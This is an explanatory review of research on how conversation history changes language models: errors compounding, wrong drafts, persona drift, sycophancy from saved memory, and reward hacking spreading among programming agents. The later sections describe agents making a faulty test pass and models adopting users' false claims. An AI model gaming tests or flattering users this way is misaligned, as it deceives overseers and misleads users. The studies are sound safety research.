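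Both effects appeared, and Sinha and colleagues call the second one self-conditioning. This is evidence that the pattern-completion account lacked, because the wrong labels in the finance experiment followed a consistent rule. Here the correct reply changes every turn, so copying an old wrong total doesn't explain the result, and the errors made the models less accurate in general. Sinha and colleagues think the models were continuing the most likely text, but they also compare the effect to a drift towards "a personality that makes errors", which is closer to the character account.

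Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy over long histories, but not the loss caused by earlier errors. When the history was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of wrong totals in the history rose.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) found that a one-word answer shifted the probability of the next answer in all 22 open models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 73 billion weights. The experiment put a "Yes" or a "No" in the model's own previous turn, after a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed in exactly one token. Armstrong traced most of the shift to one direction in each model's internal activations. Removing that direction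 left at most 17% of the effect, whereas removing a random direction left most of it.

A version of this edit that spares the first token hardly reduced the ability of 18 of the 19 post-trained models to predict ordinary text, although it changed two models' answers to questions asked on their own. It requires access to a model's internals, so users of commercial assistants can't apply it. Some of the effect is just reasonable consistency, since someone who considers chess a sport is less likely to call it mainly a hobby.

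### Why reasoning helped

Armstrong switched reasoning off, and Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in models that also replied without thinking first. When they turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, the effect disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong.

They suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed the thinking from earlier turns, which may have helped the models start fresh on each turn. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. This matters for current products because newer Claude models keep their earlier thinking in the context by default.

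Sinha and colleagues also found that the models' reasoning never referred to the earlier totals. The user's messages contain every word the model needs, so a model that can reason at length could add everything up again from the start and ignore its old replies.

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same benefit. The Gemma3 models stopped reasoning after a few turns if the earlier replies contained only totals, despite being prompted to reason, so the researchers had to leave the old reasoning in the context. Accuracy still fell when they planted errors in that reasoning.

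Telling the Gemma3 models to check the previous total helped at first, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy then collapsed. The same instruction hardly improved the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Keeping only the last few turns in the context worked much better, though only because the latest total is all this task requires.

Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words in a single message with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

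Adding numbers is much simpler than most work people give to agents. To look for the same effect in more realistic settings, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating the same mistakes until they failed. But agents also repeat mistakes when a task is too hard for them, and reading the annotated failures can't separate the two causes.

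### Wrong drafts of a hard problem

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in the context can mislead reasoning models too. They gave 11 of these models problems, each with one or two failed attempts at it, and told them to check each attempt step by step, judge whether it was correct and then write a correct solution. The attempts came from the best open models in the study, so they were plausible, and the researchers used only problems that those models solved on some tries and failed on others.

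Ten of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition met this condition, and each model attempted each one 16 times. With one wrong draft, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, a difference of one attempt in 160. Across all 60 problems from four competitions, GPT-5 fell from 86% to 83%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 96% to 94%. The stronger models still lost accuracy, but far less than GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini solved nearly all of these problems, so they may have been too easy to show a larger drop.

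The size of the loss also depended on the instructions. The table shows the percentage of attempts that were correct, averaged over the same 60 problems.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check it | Wrong draft, not told to check it | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 | 47 | 52 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51 | 36 | 37 | 43 |
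| Nemotron-32B | 76 | 61 | 62 | 71 |

GPT-OSS-20B's drop in score shrank by about two-thirds when the researchers left out the instruction to check the draft, so its large drop on AIME overstates the effect of the draft alone. For the two models at the bottom of the table, the instruction made almost no difference, and the draft alone lowered their scores by about 14 points.

The last column gives results for a prompt that repeatedly stated in capital letters that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. This warning recovered about two-thirds of Nemotron-32B's loss and half of Qwen3-32B's. It barely helped GPT-OSS-20B and made GPT-OSS-120B considerably worse. The prompt still asked the model to check the draft, so a warning without that request might have worked better for the GPT-OSS models.

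A warning looks more effective on multiple-choice questions. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B scored 71% with no draft, 41% with a wrong draft and 81% when the prompt labelled that draft as wrong. But the label also rules out one option, which makes the question easier.

Some models failed even after noticing the error. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at the attempts where GPT-OSS-20B had correctly judged the AIME draft to be wrong, it solved only 28.5%. Nemotron-32B solved 93.3% in the same situation, more than it solved without a draft. Models are more likely to spot errors in problems they understand, so these attempts probably include more of the easier problems, which makes GPT-OSS-20B's low score more striking.

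### Measuring the resemblance to a draft

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out what the models took from the drafts. In this game, a player combines four whole numbers with the basic arithmetic operations to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The researchers measured tree edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into another.

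Suppose a model is given a failed draft for making 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6: (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which equals 25. One correct solution, (6 × 4) × (3 − 2), is at a distance of 1 from the draft because only the plus sign changes. Another, (2 × 6) + (3 × 4), is at a distance of 4. If the model finds both solutions equally often without the draft but tends to find the first after reading it, the model has reused part of the draft's structure.

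Models wrote solutions closer to the wrong draft when they had read it than when they had not. This held even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong, and when the researchers removed a sentence allowing the model to reuse sound ideas. As the example shows, a similar solution isn't necessarily a bad one. But if the draft starts from an unworkable idea, a model that stays close to it will waste its effort on small repairs.

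When GPT-OSS-20B revised its own solution over several rounds, its accuracy gradually declined. Having the same model write independent solutions and take a majority vote raised accuracy.

### Whether the two results conflict

Sinha and colleagues found that thinking removes the influence of earlier errors, but Cheng and colleagues found a large influence in models that think. Both groups tested Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, and these models resisted the errors only in the first study, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks.

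In the running-total task, the earlier errors are only numbers, and a model can get the right answer by a simple procedure without using them. In the competition problems, the hard part is finding the right approach. The draft already contains a complete approach, and the prompt usually includes an instruction to study it. Reasoning may protect a model that can easily recompute the answer from the user's messages, but help much less when the earlier answer suggests how to think about the problem. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study varied these features separately.

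More reasoning doesn't reliably remove other influences from the context either. Anchoring is when an estimate moves towards a number mentioned beforehand. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), larger reasoning budgets didn't reduce anchoring in language models. Asking a model to restate the number before answering lowered anchoring on all five test items, but five items are too few to rule out chance, and anchoring increased in one model.

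*Reasoning Shift* (2026) also reports that irrelevant material in the context shortened models' reasoning. Asking for more thorough work made the reasoning longer both with and without that material, so the gap remained. Cheng and colleagues compared wrong drafts with no draft, rather than with unrelated text of the same length, so shorter reasoning from the added text could account for part of the loss they measured.

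### Repeated mistakes and suggestions from users

The wrong answer can also come from the user. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) compared two situations. In one, the user adds a wrong suggestion to the question, beginning "I think the correct answer is". In the other, the model appears to have given the same wrong answer in one or more earlier turns, and the user asks the question again. They call it "pigeonholing" when such a context confines a model to a narrow set of answers.

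Three commercial models answered 43 questions about shapes and their intersections:

| Model | No error in context (%) | Two wrong answers from the assistant (%) | Wrong suggestion from the user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |

Across these results, the paper reports an average fall of 38% relative to the original score. The falls range from 6% for Sonnet 4.6 with the assistant's errors to 64% for GPT-4.1. In percentage points, the average fall is about 21.

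The corresponding average for coding is 40%, but it is a poor guide to ordinary programming because the researchers chose, for each model, 50 problems that it had failed on its first try. These problems are near the limit of the model's ability, where a wrong suggestion should do the most harm. A small drop from a low score can also be a large percentage.

Nam and colleagues also varied the number of repeated mistakes. They gave small open models six multiple-choice tests of logic, science and social reasoning, and averaged the scores across tests.

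| Model | No mistakes | One | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 52.3 | 49.3 |

The first mistake did the most damage, and each later one added a little more. Bigelow and colleagues found the same diminishing returns for examples in the context.

Most of the new errors repeated the planted wrong answer. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions with four options, 65% to 94% of the wrong answers from seven open models matched the planted one after five repeated mistakes, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. In the running total, by contrast, errors made other errors more likely. The two effects may need different remedies, since ruling out a known wrong answer does not help a model that has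 become more error-prone in general.

Correct examples can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In one programming exercise, the program has to decide whether a single swap can turn three shuffled letters into "abc". Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually solved it by counting the letters out of place. The researchers then presented a cruder program, which lists the answer for all six arrangements, five times as the model's own earlier answer. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote identical programs in all 50 attempts, where it had previously written 13 different ones. The test had only five exercises, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept most of its variety. On one collection of open-ended questions, however, Gemini's average number of distinct replies in 50 attempts fell from about 49 to 8 after it had seen the same reply five times.

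The models also changed sides on controversial claims. They normally went against their usual answer in fewer than 5% of attempts, but this rose to 28% when the opposite answer appeared as their own earlier reply and to 18% when the user supported it. Sonnet 4.6 had resisted errors best in the shape questions but changed sides most often here, in 40% of attempts when the opposite answer appeared as its own. A model that resists factual errors can therefore still have unstable opinions.

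### Filtering drafts and training on planted errors

Cheng and colleagues tried to filter out the harmful part of a draft before the model used it. The model first writes a general plan without seeing the draft, much as the analyser wrote its specification before seeing the assistant's answers. It then keeps only the steps of the draft that seem correct and fit the plan, and uses them to solve the problem. On the 60 competition problems, Nemotron-32B scored 82% with filtering, above its score with no draft, while Qwen3-32B scored 47%, slightly below its score with no draft. Filtering at least doubles the computation, and a developer willing to use that much could instead have the model start again without the draft.

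Both groups also tried training. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. They trained it to reuse a correct draft and to start over after finding an error. Its score on the ten AIME problems with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. Over all 60 problems, its score rose only from 18% to 26%, and it made less use of correct drafts. The untrained model had scored 40% on the same 60 problems without the instruction to check the draft, so removing that instruction worked better than this training.

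Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on questions with wrong answers planted in the context. Accuracy in the presence of planted errors was 43% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions when the errors came from the assistant, and 60% higher when they came from the user. For user errors, accuracy averaged about 52% instead of 33%. The gains carried over to tests not used in training, though Qwen3-4B did not improve on the logic and science tests. All three models were small, with 2 to 4 billion weights.

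One result suggests that the models may have learned simply to avoid any answer that appears in their context. After this training, Gemma-2-2B scored 14% on GPQA on a first attempt without planted errors, but 34% with three planted mistakes. Ruling out the planted answer and guessing among the other three options would score 33%. A model that does this will do well on this test but badly when a user's suggestion is right.

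The training also did little to help models with their own mistakes. When Qwen3-4B tried the GPQA questions three times in a row with its previous answers in the context, it reached 54% after training with planted errors and 53% after ordinary training. Nam and colleagues point out that resisting a misleading answer doesn't enable a model to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

The effect of planted errors seems to depend on which problem they come from. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes training a mathematics model with wrong drafts in its context. When the drafts were failed attempts at the same problem, the model learned to make small edits to them, which the paper calls an "anchoring trap". When the drafts came from other problems, the model avoided this trap and its reasoning became longer and more varied.

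### Which remedies to use, and a test for current models

Size alone is a poor remedy, since self-conditioning affected even the largest models that answered without reasoning. Turning on reasoning is the best choice when the user's messages contain everything the model needs for a fresh answer. When a failed attempt at a hard problem must stay in the context, filtering it is more reliable than labelling it, because labels helped the Nemotron and Qwen3 models but not GPT-OSS. Training on planted errors is promising for small models but could make them distrust correct suggestions. The strongest reasoning models lost only a few points on competition problems, so they may not need any of these remedies for drafts on such problems.

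A test of models from late 2026 should use the same problems throughout and vary the features that differ between the two main studies. The earlier error could be a bare answer or a full worked attempt, on the same problem or a different one. Each version should run with reasoning off, brief and extended, with and without a warning, and with earlier thinking kept or removed. Correct drafts and unrelated text of the same length would serve as controls.

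The problems should be hard enough that the models fail some of them even without a draft, or near-perfect scores will hide the effect. The test also needs far more than ten problems, because detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,100 independent attempts per condition. If extended reasoning removed the effect of bare answers but not of worked attempts, the difference between the tasks would explain the conflicting results. If it removed both effects, contextual drag would be a weakness of earlier and smaller models.

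## Whether long conversations change a model's opinions and character

When a model's stated opinion on gun control changes, or it starts to write like a different character, researchers can only compare its answers with the ones it gave earlier, because there is no right answer to check them against as there is in arithmetic. A difference shows that the context had an effect, but the model may have adopted a new view, be playing a role, or be responding to a good argument.

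### Opinions before and after talking and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, gave them a task that filled the context, and then asked the same questions again.

In the talking condition, two models discussed a question for up to ten rounds. In some discussions, each model argued its own side. In others, one tried to persuade the other with an assigned technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. In the reading condition, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, summarised it, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

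The main score is the share of questions on which a model switched between two opposing options. After debate, GPT-5 switched on 54.7% of questions. Models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and movement away from the original side counted as positive, so going from 80 to 50 scores 30. By this measure, GPT-5 moved 29.2 points on average.

| Model | Opinion changed after debate (%) | Action changed after debate (%) | Opinion changed after reading (%) | Action changed after reading (%) |
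|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

The debate figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because Geng and colleagues chose questions the models disagreed on. Some of GPT-5's changes may also have been improvements. Claude often refused the risky requests and argued that they were harmful, so GPT-5 may have moved towards caution.

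Random variation can't explain most of the effect of reading. After a web research task, which left mainly short excerpts in its context, GPT-5 changed its answers to only 1.7% of the survey questions. But the reading condition also involved writing, because the prompt asked for a summary of passages that "fully capture the spirit of the document". The model therefore restated the author's case in its own turn just before the survey.

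Models' stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds of persuasion, while their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. To measure actions, the researchers gave models tasks in which each choice implied an opinion. For example, booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. Some tasks required a choice between tools. Another model judged which side each choice favoured.

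The paper's abstract says the changes in behaviour align with the changes in stated belief, but its results section calls the two partly misaligned. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its opinions after debate, and GPT-5 did the opposite. Overall rates also can't show whether a model's actions and opinions changed on the same questions. The test is good evidence that context affects what a model does, but weak evidence that its actions follow its stated opinions.

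Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text changed the answers. With three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answers in 90% of cases, and the rate stayed the same after they blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each survey topic. They conclude that the broader framing matters more than the relevant information. However, the rate was also 90% when Grok 4 was given only the 50 most relevant sentences, so for this model either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was enough on its own.

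### True and false answers inside the model

A model that gives a new answer might still represent the old one internally as true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examines whether this happens.

While a model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Multiplying each number in a list by a fixed weight and adding the results gives a single score. If one set of weights gives high scores to true answers and low scores to false ones, the model has a linear representation of factuality. It is called linear because the score is a weighted sum, and the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

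Lampinen and colleagues fitted the weights on yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They supplied both answers to each question, recorded the activations at "Yes" and "No", and subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, for example, the margin is 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the margin is −3, and the false answer is now on the factual side.

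The scores from their first direction reversed, even for basic science questions, when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the context showed a few reversed answers. The direction was apparently tracking which answer the situation called for, so the researchers fitted a new one, with opposite-day examples included, that separated true from false answers in both situations.

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Even with the new direction, true and false answers about the topic of the conversation swapped sides, while those about general facts mostly stayed in place. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

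| Questions | Correct with no conversation (%) | Correct after consciousness conversation (%) | Correct after chakra conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The researchers marked the model correct when it denied having conscious experience, but that judgment is open to dispute. The chakra questions are less ambiguous.

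Other tests suggest that the model was playing a role. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly affected the scores. Lampinen and colleagues think these results fit better with a model adapting to its current role than with a fundamental change in what it knows or believes.

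They also point out several limits. They tested only a few conversations, and asking a question may itself change the role. They measured the activations after supplying an answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the representation causes the model's answers. It does show that a lie detector calibrated on short prompts could fail later in a conversation, because a false statement may by then look factual.

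### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured changes of character more directly in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including consultant, reviewer, ghost and bard. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers that fitted the role to get one vector per role.

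These vectors varied most along a dimension with fantastical characters at one end and professional roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The models' normal answers lay close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for normal answers minus the average of the role vectors. A model that is high on this axis is close to its usual character.

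They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another language model as the user. All three models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing. The models drifted well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical conversations about AI.

The user's messages help explain the difference. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away. The latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in a model's position on the axis.

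The user's latest message explained only about 10% of the variance in the change from the model's previous reply. This is weak evidence that the earlier conversation matters, because the change also depends on what the previous reply was like, so we would expect a low figure even if the earlier conversation had no effect on the new reply. Sending the same message after different conversations would be a better test. Much of the apparent drift may come from users' messages becoming more personal as they talk.

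In one example, Qwen was cautious at the start of a conversation about AI consciousness, but when the user later mentioned worried relatives, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." Drifting from the Assistant persona doesn't always lead to harm, since the angel and demon personas are about equally far from it. But replies close to the Assistant persona rarely led to harmful answers on the next turn, and harmful answers tended to become more common as replies moved further from it.

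To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position and τ is the minimum. If τ is 10, the formula adds 3 units along the axis when the position is 7 and changes nothing when it is 12. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign a harmful persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Capping requires access to a model's internals. The three models are also older, don't use reasoning and were not at the frontier.

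### Personal questions after hours of coding

Coding kept models in character in these short simulations, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found changes after long coding sessions in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 real sessions with programming agents. At chosen points, they copied the context, used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session.

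The researchers compared each answer with one given after meaningless filler text of the same length. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual Assistant manner. After filler, a model might say that it has no preferences, which scores 3. After a real work session, it might choose Python, which scores 0. The main comparison tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns. For 17 of them, the real session changed the score by at least 0.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83, while the score of one small Cohere model rose slightly. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5's score fell by 1.20 and GPT-6's hardly changed.

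The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Lu and colleagues measured models that were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions, which are closer to the messages that caused drift on the Assistant Axis.

Choosing Python is also a mild departure from character. Across all 57 sessions, the main model's score fell by only 0.165 points on average, and judges from five model families disagreed on whether it fell at all. The models' ranking was more consistent than the size of the effect. When asked for a single command and nothing else, Anthropic's models also broke the format more often after the real session, and several other models wrote much longer replies.

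Drift was already present at the first measurement and did not build up steadily. Text from an unrelated session had about the same effect as the model's own session. These results count against the idea that a model's character wears away over thousands of steps. A modest amount of real work seems enough to change how a model answers personal questions.

### Summaries and reminders as remedies

Summarising the history did not reliably reset this drift. The software replaced older material with a summary 169 times across the sessions. On average, the gap between real and filler contexts changed by −0.03 points, within the range that Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as negligible. This may be because a summary of real work is still about that work.

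One reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models close to the maximum score. But the reminder included the words "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which is almost the answer the scoring rewards, so the models may just have followed a new instruction. The reminder also helped them keep to output formats, but no more than a placebo message with nothing about the model's character. Ding and colleagues therefore describe the reminder as a general reset rather than a specific cure for drift.

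Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared how different reminders affect drift away from an assigned character in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, language models rated the student's ADHD symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

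Some conversations had reminders at fixed points, and others only when the rating had moved too far from its first value. The last column compares the rate of decline after the second rating with the rate without reminders.

| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| "Remember your persona", fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| "Remember your persona", when needed | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
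| Full character description, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full character description, when needed | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific corrections, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after drift had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. The reminder's content mattered more. To produce the specific corrections, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first ratings and wrote two to four sentences on what to change. Most of the decline that remained with this method happened before the first reminder.

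The software removed each reminder after one reply, and ratings fell again between reminders. Ding and colleagues inserted their reminder once and saw no decay over the periods they tested. Leaving a reminder in the context may therefore help, though the two studies measured different kinds of drift.

### What saved memory keeps

A new conversation removes the old context, but saved memory can bring part of it back. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether saved memory makes models more sycophantic, that is, more inclined to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken view about science, medicine or morality. A model then answered a related question with either the full conversation in its context or only the notes that a memory system had extracted from it.

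The researchers counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no context. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, the rate was 5.7% with the full conversation and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% with notes from three commercial memory systems. On science and medicine questions, the rate stayed below 4% in every condition. The moral questions came from stories where people broadly agree on the right action, so the model wasn't just respecting the user's values on a disputed issue.

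The system with the highest rate supplied an average of only 47 tokens of notes, so length is not the problem. The notes tended to keep the user's claim and leave out the assistant's objections. With that system, the rate hardly changed when the assistant criticised the user's view, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction.

This qualifies the advice to delete a model's earlier answers. Deleting them often removes a mistake when a request arrived in pieces, but it may also remove the model's correction of a user's error.

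Simulated users may express their mistakes more clearly than real ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real chats from 38 people. When asked for personal advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45% more likely to side with the user if it had a memory profile of that person, and Claude Sonnet 4 was 33% more likely. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

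Agents that write their own notes can make the problem worse. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), saving a user's claim raised the failure rate in later chats from 35.6% to 68.1%. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim more authoritatively than the user had stated it.

### How conduct spreads between agents

When several models work together, each one's output becomes part of the others' context. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate for 20 turns. Each model settled into a characteristic style when debating a copy of itself. When different models debated, they pulled each other towards their own styles, some more strongly than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

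Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads too. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a separate run of a model. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve and not to tailor their code to the tests. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

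When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each marked accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a cheat marked accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when the record was empty. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats, one cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

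Vaid considers two explanations, that an accepted cheat acts as permission and that it shows agents a method that works. The permission explanation fits the effect of the sentence about acceptance. It also fits the drop in copying from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68% is still high, and in another experiment, where an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Both explanations seem partly right.

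If the character account is right, an agent's own past cheating should influence it more than a teammate's, because it is stronger evidence of the agent's character. Vaid found a small difference in the other direction. Agents copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it appeared as a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

The cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. After seeing a record with an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record.

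Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which nothing was marked as accepted. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating depended heavily on the task, though, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

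### Changed belief, role play or reasonable updating

A model that changes its answer may now be treating the new view as true for the rest of the conversation, with or without good reason. It may also be expressing the view as part of a role, as the persona selection model would suggest. Or it may be updating reasonably, as a careful reader would after a good argument.

Reasonable updating may explain some of GPT-5's changes in debate, but it can't explain why models in the pigeonholing study changed sides after a planted reply that gave no argument. It also fits poorly with agents that copied a cheat that a reviewer had already rejected.

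The role-play account has the best direct evidence, since the internal scores in the scripted argument followed whichever side was speaking. It explains the effect of saved memory less well, because a short note about a user's opinion gives the assistant no role to play, unless that role is simply to be agreeable. The intent account explains this effect more simply: the model takes the note as a sign of the kind of answer the user wants.

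Starting a new conversation without saved memory can't settle the question, because the original opinion should return in all three cases. A better experiment would use questions with known answers and change one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Change to the experiment | Changed belief | Role play | Reasonable updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments replace sound ones | Similar shift | Similar shift | Much smaller shift |
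| A document makes the case instead of the assistant | Similar shift | Smaller shift | Similar shift |
| A later task depends on the answer but doesn't mention the discussion | New view persists | Original view returns | New view persists |

The later task should involve a real choice, such as which tool to use, because telling a model to drop its role might only give it another one. Changed belief would be the best description if the model's choices followed the new view as often after flawed arguments as after sound ones, regardless of whether the assistant or a document had made the case.
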